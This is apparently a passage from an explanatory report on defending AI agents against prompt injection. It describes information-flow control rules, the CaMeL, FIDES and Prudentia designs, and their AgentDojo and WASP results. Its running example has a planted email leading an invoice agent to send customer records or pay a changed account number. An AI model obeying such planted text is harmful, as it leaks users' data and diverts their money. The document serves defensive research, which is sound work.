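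An action can be harmful even if the user asked for it. If a user asked the agent to pay the invoices, a changed account number would still make the payment harmful. A user who asked for a tidy folder wanted some files deleted, but presumably not the only copy of the credentials.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that makes a similar comparison automatically. It checks each of the browser agent's actions against the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. In Anthropic's tests, attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and never with both this classifier and the probes that screen web content. Because Anthropic added both safeguards, the result doesn't show how much the comparison contributed.

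A vague request makes it much harder to judge whether an action is what the user asked for. OpenAI warns users against instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for planted text to mislead the agent. They also give the approver little to compare an action with, since almost anything could count as needed.

### What the makers tell users to check

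OpenAI advises users to review the details of an action before confirming it and to check that they are comfortable with any information it would share. It also suggests limiting the agent's access, for instance by using the logged-out mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser when a task doesn't require signing in.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends reviewing proposed actions, especially on new websites, and using a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. It also advises users to stop the task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information.

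Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to review Gemini's plan before the task starts and confirm that Gemini has understood the request, the page and their personal information. Gemini then chooses which websites to use and may share that information with those sites.

In this advice, OpenAI and Anthropic both direct users to the action itself, and neither suggests asking the agent for an assurance. This is sensible, but it requires attention that approvers often don't give. Anthropic nevertheless holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

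### Labels that follow the data

Some designs protect the user without relying on anyone's assurance or attention. They use information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in three steps:

1. Label the data. When a tool returns something, the software records whether it is trusted or untrusted, and who may read it.
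2. Carry the labels forward. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.
3. Check the labels. Before a consequential tool call runs, a program compares its labels with a fixed rule. If the call breaks the rule, the program blocks it or asks a person.

In the simplest version, a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its prompt, because the software can't determine which parts influenced it. Combining trusted (T) and untrusted (U) text therefore produces untrusted output, written T ⊔ U = U.

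Two rules cover most cases. The trusted-action rule permits a call only if the agent's prompt contained no untrusted data when it decided on the call. The permitted-flow rule lets an agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

In the invoice example, the agent decided to send the spreadsheet after reading outside emails, so the call breaks the trusted-action rule. The recipient isn't among the people who may read the customer records, so it also breaks the permitted-flow rule. The program can stop the call without determining whether the email is an attack. It would do so even if the verification service were real, regardless of the agent's explanation.

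### CaMeL and FIDES

Applied directly, the trusted-action rule would stop an agent from doing much, because once the invoice agent had opened one outside email, every later action subject to the rule would need approval. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Both build on a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and uses tools without ever reading untrusted content, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

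In Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a complete program before it sees any outside data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs this program and stores the quarantined model's answers as labeled variables. Planted text can change a variable's value but can't give the planning model instructions.

For the invoice task, the program would search the mailbox, extract the amounts and compare them with the payments. It would have no step that emails a customer list, and a planted email couldn't add one. If the user had asked for payments, a planted email could still supply a false account number, but a rule could then stop the payment because the number would be labeled as coming from an outsider.

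FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. The planning model can also open a variable, but its prompt then becomes untrusted, and many actions would then break a rule. For some tasks, it can instead send the quarantined model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. Planted text could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the planning model through a yes or no.

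Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4o. Excluding misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without rules and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent. However, they had labeled the data fields used in AgentDojo's attacks as untrusted. This result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but in a real product nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

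The rules also protect the agent's actions better than its replies. An injection could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and Costa and colleagues don't treat replies to the user as consequential, so a protected agent could still give a false assurance. But its reply would also carry a label, so the software could warn the user that the reply depends on an outsider's email.

### Tasks that depend on outside content

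The rules also prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks. This table shows the share that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

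Part of this loss came from the model's difficulty in working with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model can't remove the whole loss, because some tasks require what the rules forbid. In many banking tasks, for example, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. The right steps depended on the data's content in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks.

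*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, and suggests that a verified signature on the documentation could justify a looser rule. Paying an invoice raises a similar difficulty, because the account number normally comes from the supplier. A rule based on labels can't establish whether the number is genuine, but it can refer the payment to a person for approval and show where the number came from. The person can then check the number against the contract.

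### How many actions can run without approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons overlook the main benefit of the rules. Earlier tests required protected agents to finish without human help but let unprotected agents take any action. In real products, an unprotected agent usually has to ask before consequential actions, while a protected agent needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule.

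The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, therefore measure how much approval each agent needs. For each task i, let vᵢ be the number of tool calls that need approval:

- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of vᵢ over all the tasks the agent completes.
- TCR@k, the task completion rate at k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ no greater than k. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes without asking anyone.

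Prudentia is a version of FIDES that takes the system's rules into account when it plans. It has to justify opening a variable, and it can ask the user to endorse a text as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action.

On AgentDojo, the average results with GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Total approvals needed |
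|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every 11. The advantage depends on the model, though. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approval. The total number of approvals can also make an unreliable agent look good, because it leaves out the tasks the agent fails.

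A second benchmark, WASP, used simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed an approver would allow the calls a task needed and stop every attack, which real approvers often fail to do. Fewer requests might help people pay attention, but an endorsement makes a single mistake more serious. If the user in the invoice example endorsed the planted email because it looked like a routine announcement, the agent could send the customer list without asking again.

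The rules also don't catch honest mistakes. An agent tidying a folder of the user's own files could delete .env.old without breaking either rule, because no outsider influenced the decision. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defense against attacks, so it would be unwise to stop asking for approval just because the labels satisfy both rules.

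### Writing the rules and using them in products

Someone has to label each tool's data and decide which rule applies to each action. *SPA* (2026) warns that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee depends on those policies being correct and complete. *APPA* (2026) reduces the initial work by letting an agent use tools that nobody has labeled yet. It keeps track of the missing labels and allows an action only if it would also pass with those labels filled in. In long tasks, so much data can mix that everything ends up with every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

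*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through a graphical interface. The planning model writes a program with many branches before the agent looks at the screen. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but an attacker could still mislead the agent into taking a harmful branch. Labels and rules help less here because a click, unlike a tool for sending email, has no fixed meaning.

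*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studied teams of agents. When CaMeL protected each agent separately, a few attacks succeeded because outside text ended up in the instructions that one agent gave another. None succeeded after the researchers separated instructions from data in messages between agents.

Adoption still seems limited. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that developers could use FIDES in its Agent Framework. Microsoft also wrote that most agents in production rely on a defensive prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions, though it had an interest in making the alternatives to FIDES look weak.

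Other companies have borrowed parts of the idea. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, but the critic is a model that judges actions, so it can't offer the same guarantee as a fixed rule. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to extract only specific fields from outside data and never let that data directly control what an agent does.

### Making a wrong approval less costly

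Microsoft's rule of thumb is that a model's mistake or an attacker can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. Limiting what the agent can do therefore limits the damage from a wrong approval. If the invoice agent had lacked access to the customer records, the user couldn't have approved sending them to a stranger. Parker explains that Chrome applies the same principle by restricting its agent to websites relevant to the task.

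OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects that customers will sometimes mislead the worker, so its software limits the size of a refund. A cap on an agent's payments works the same way. If a payment has a 20% chance of being unsafe and refusing a safe one costs $20 in delay, approving makes sense only when the possible loss is below $80. A $50 cap would keep every payment below $80.

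Reversible actions also reduce the harm from mistakes. An agent can move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day so that the user has time to cancel it. But nobody can take back a customer list once a stranger has read it, so it is safer to limit the agent's access to confidential data from the start.
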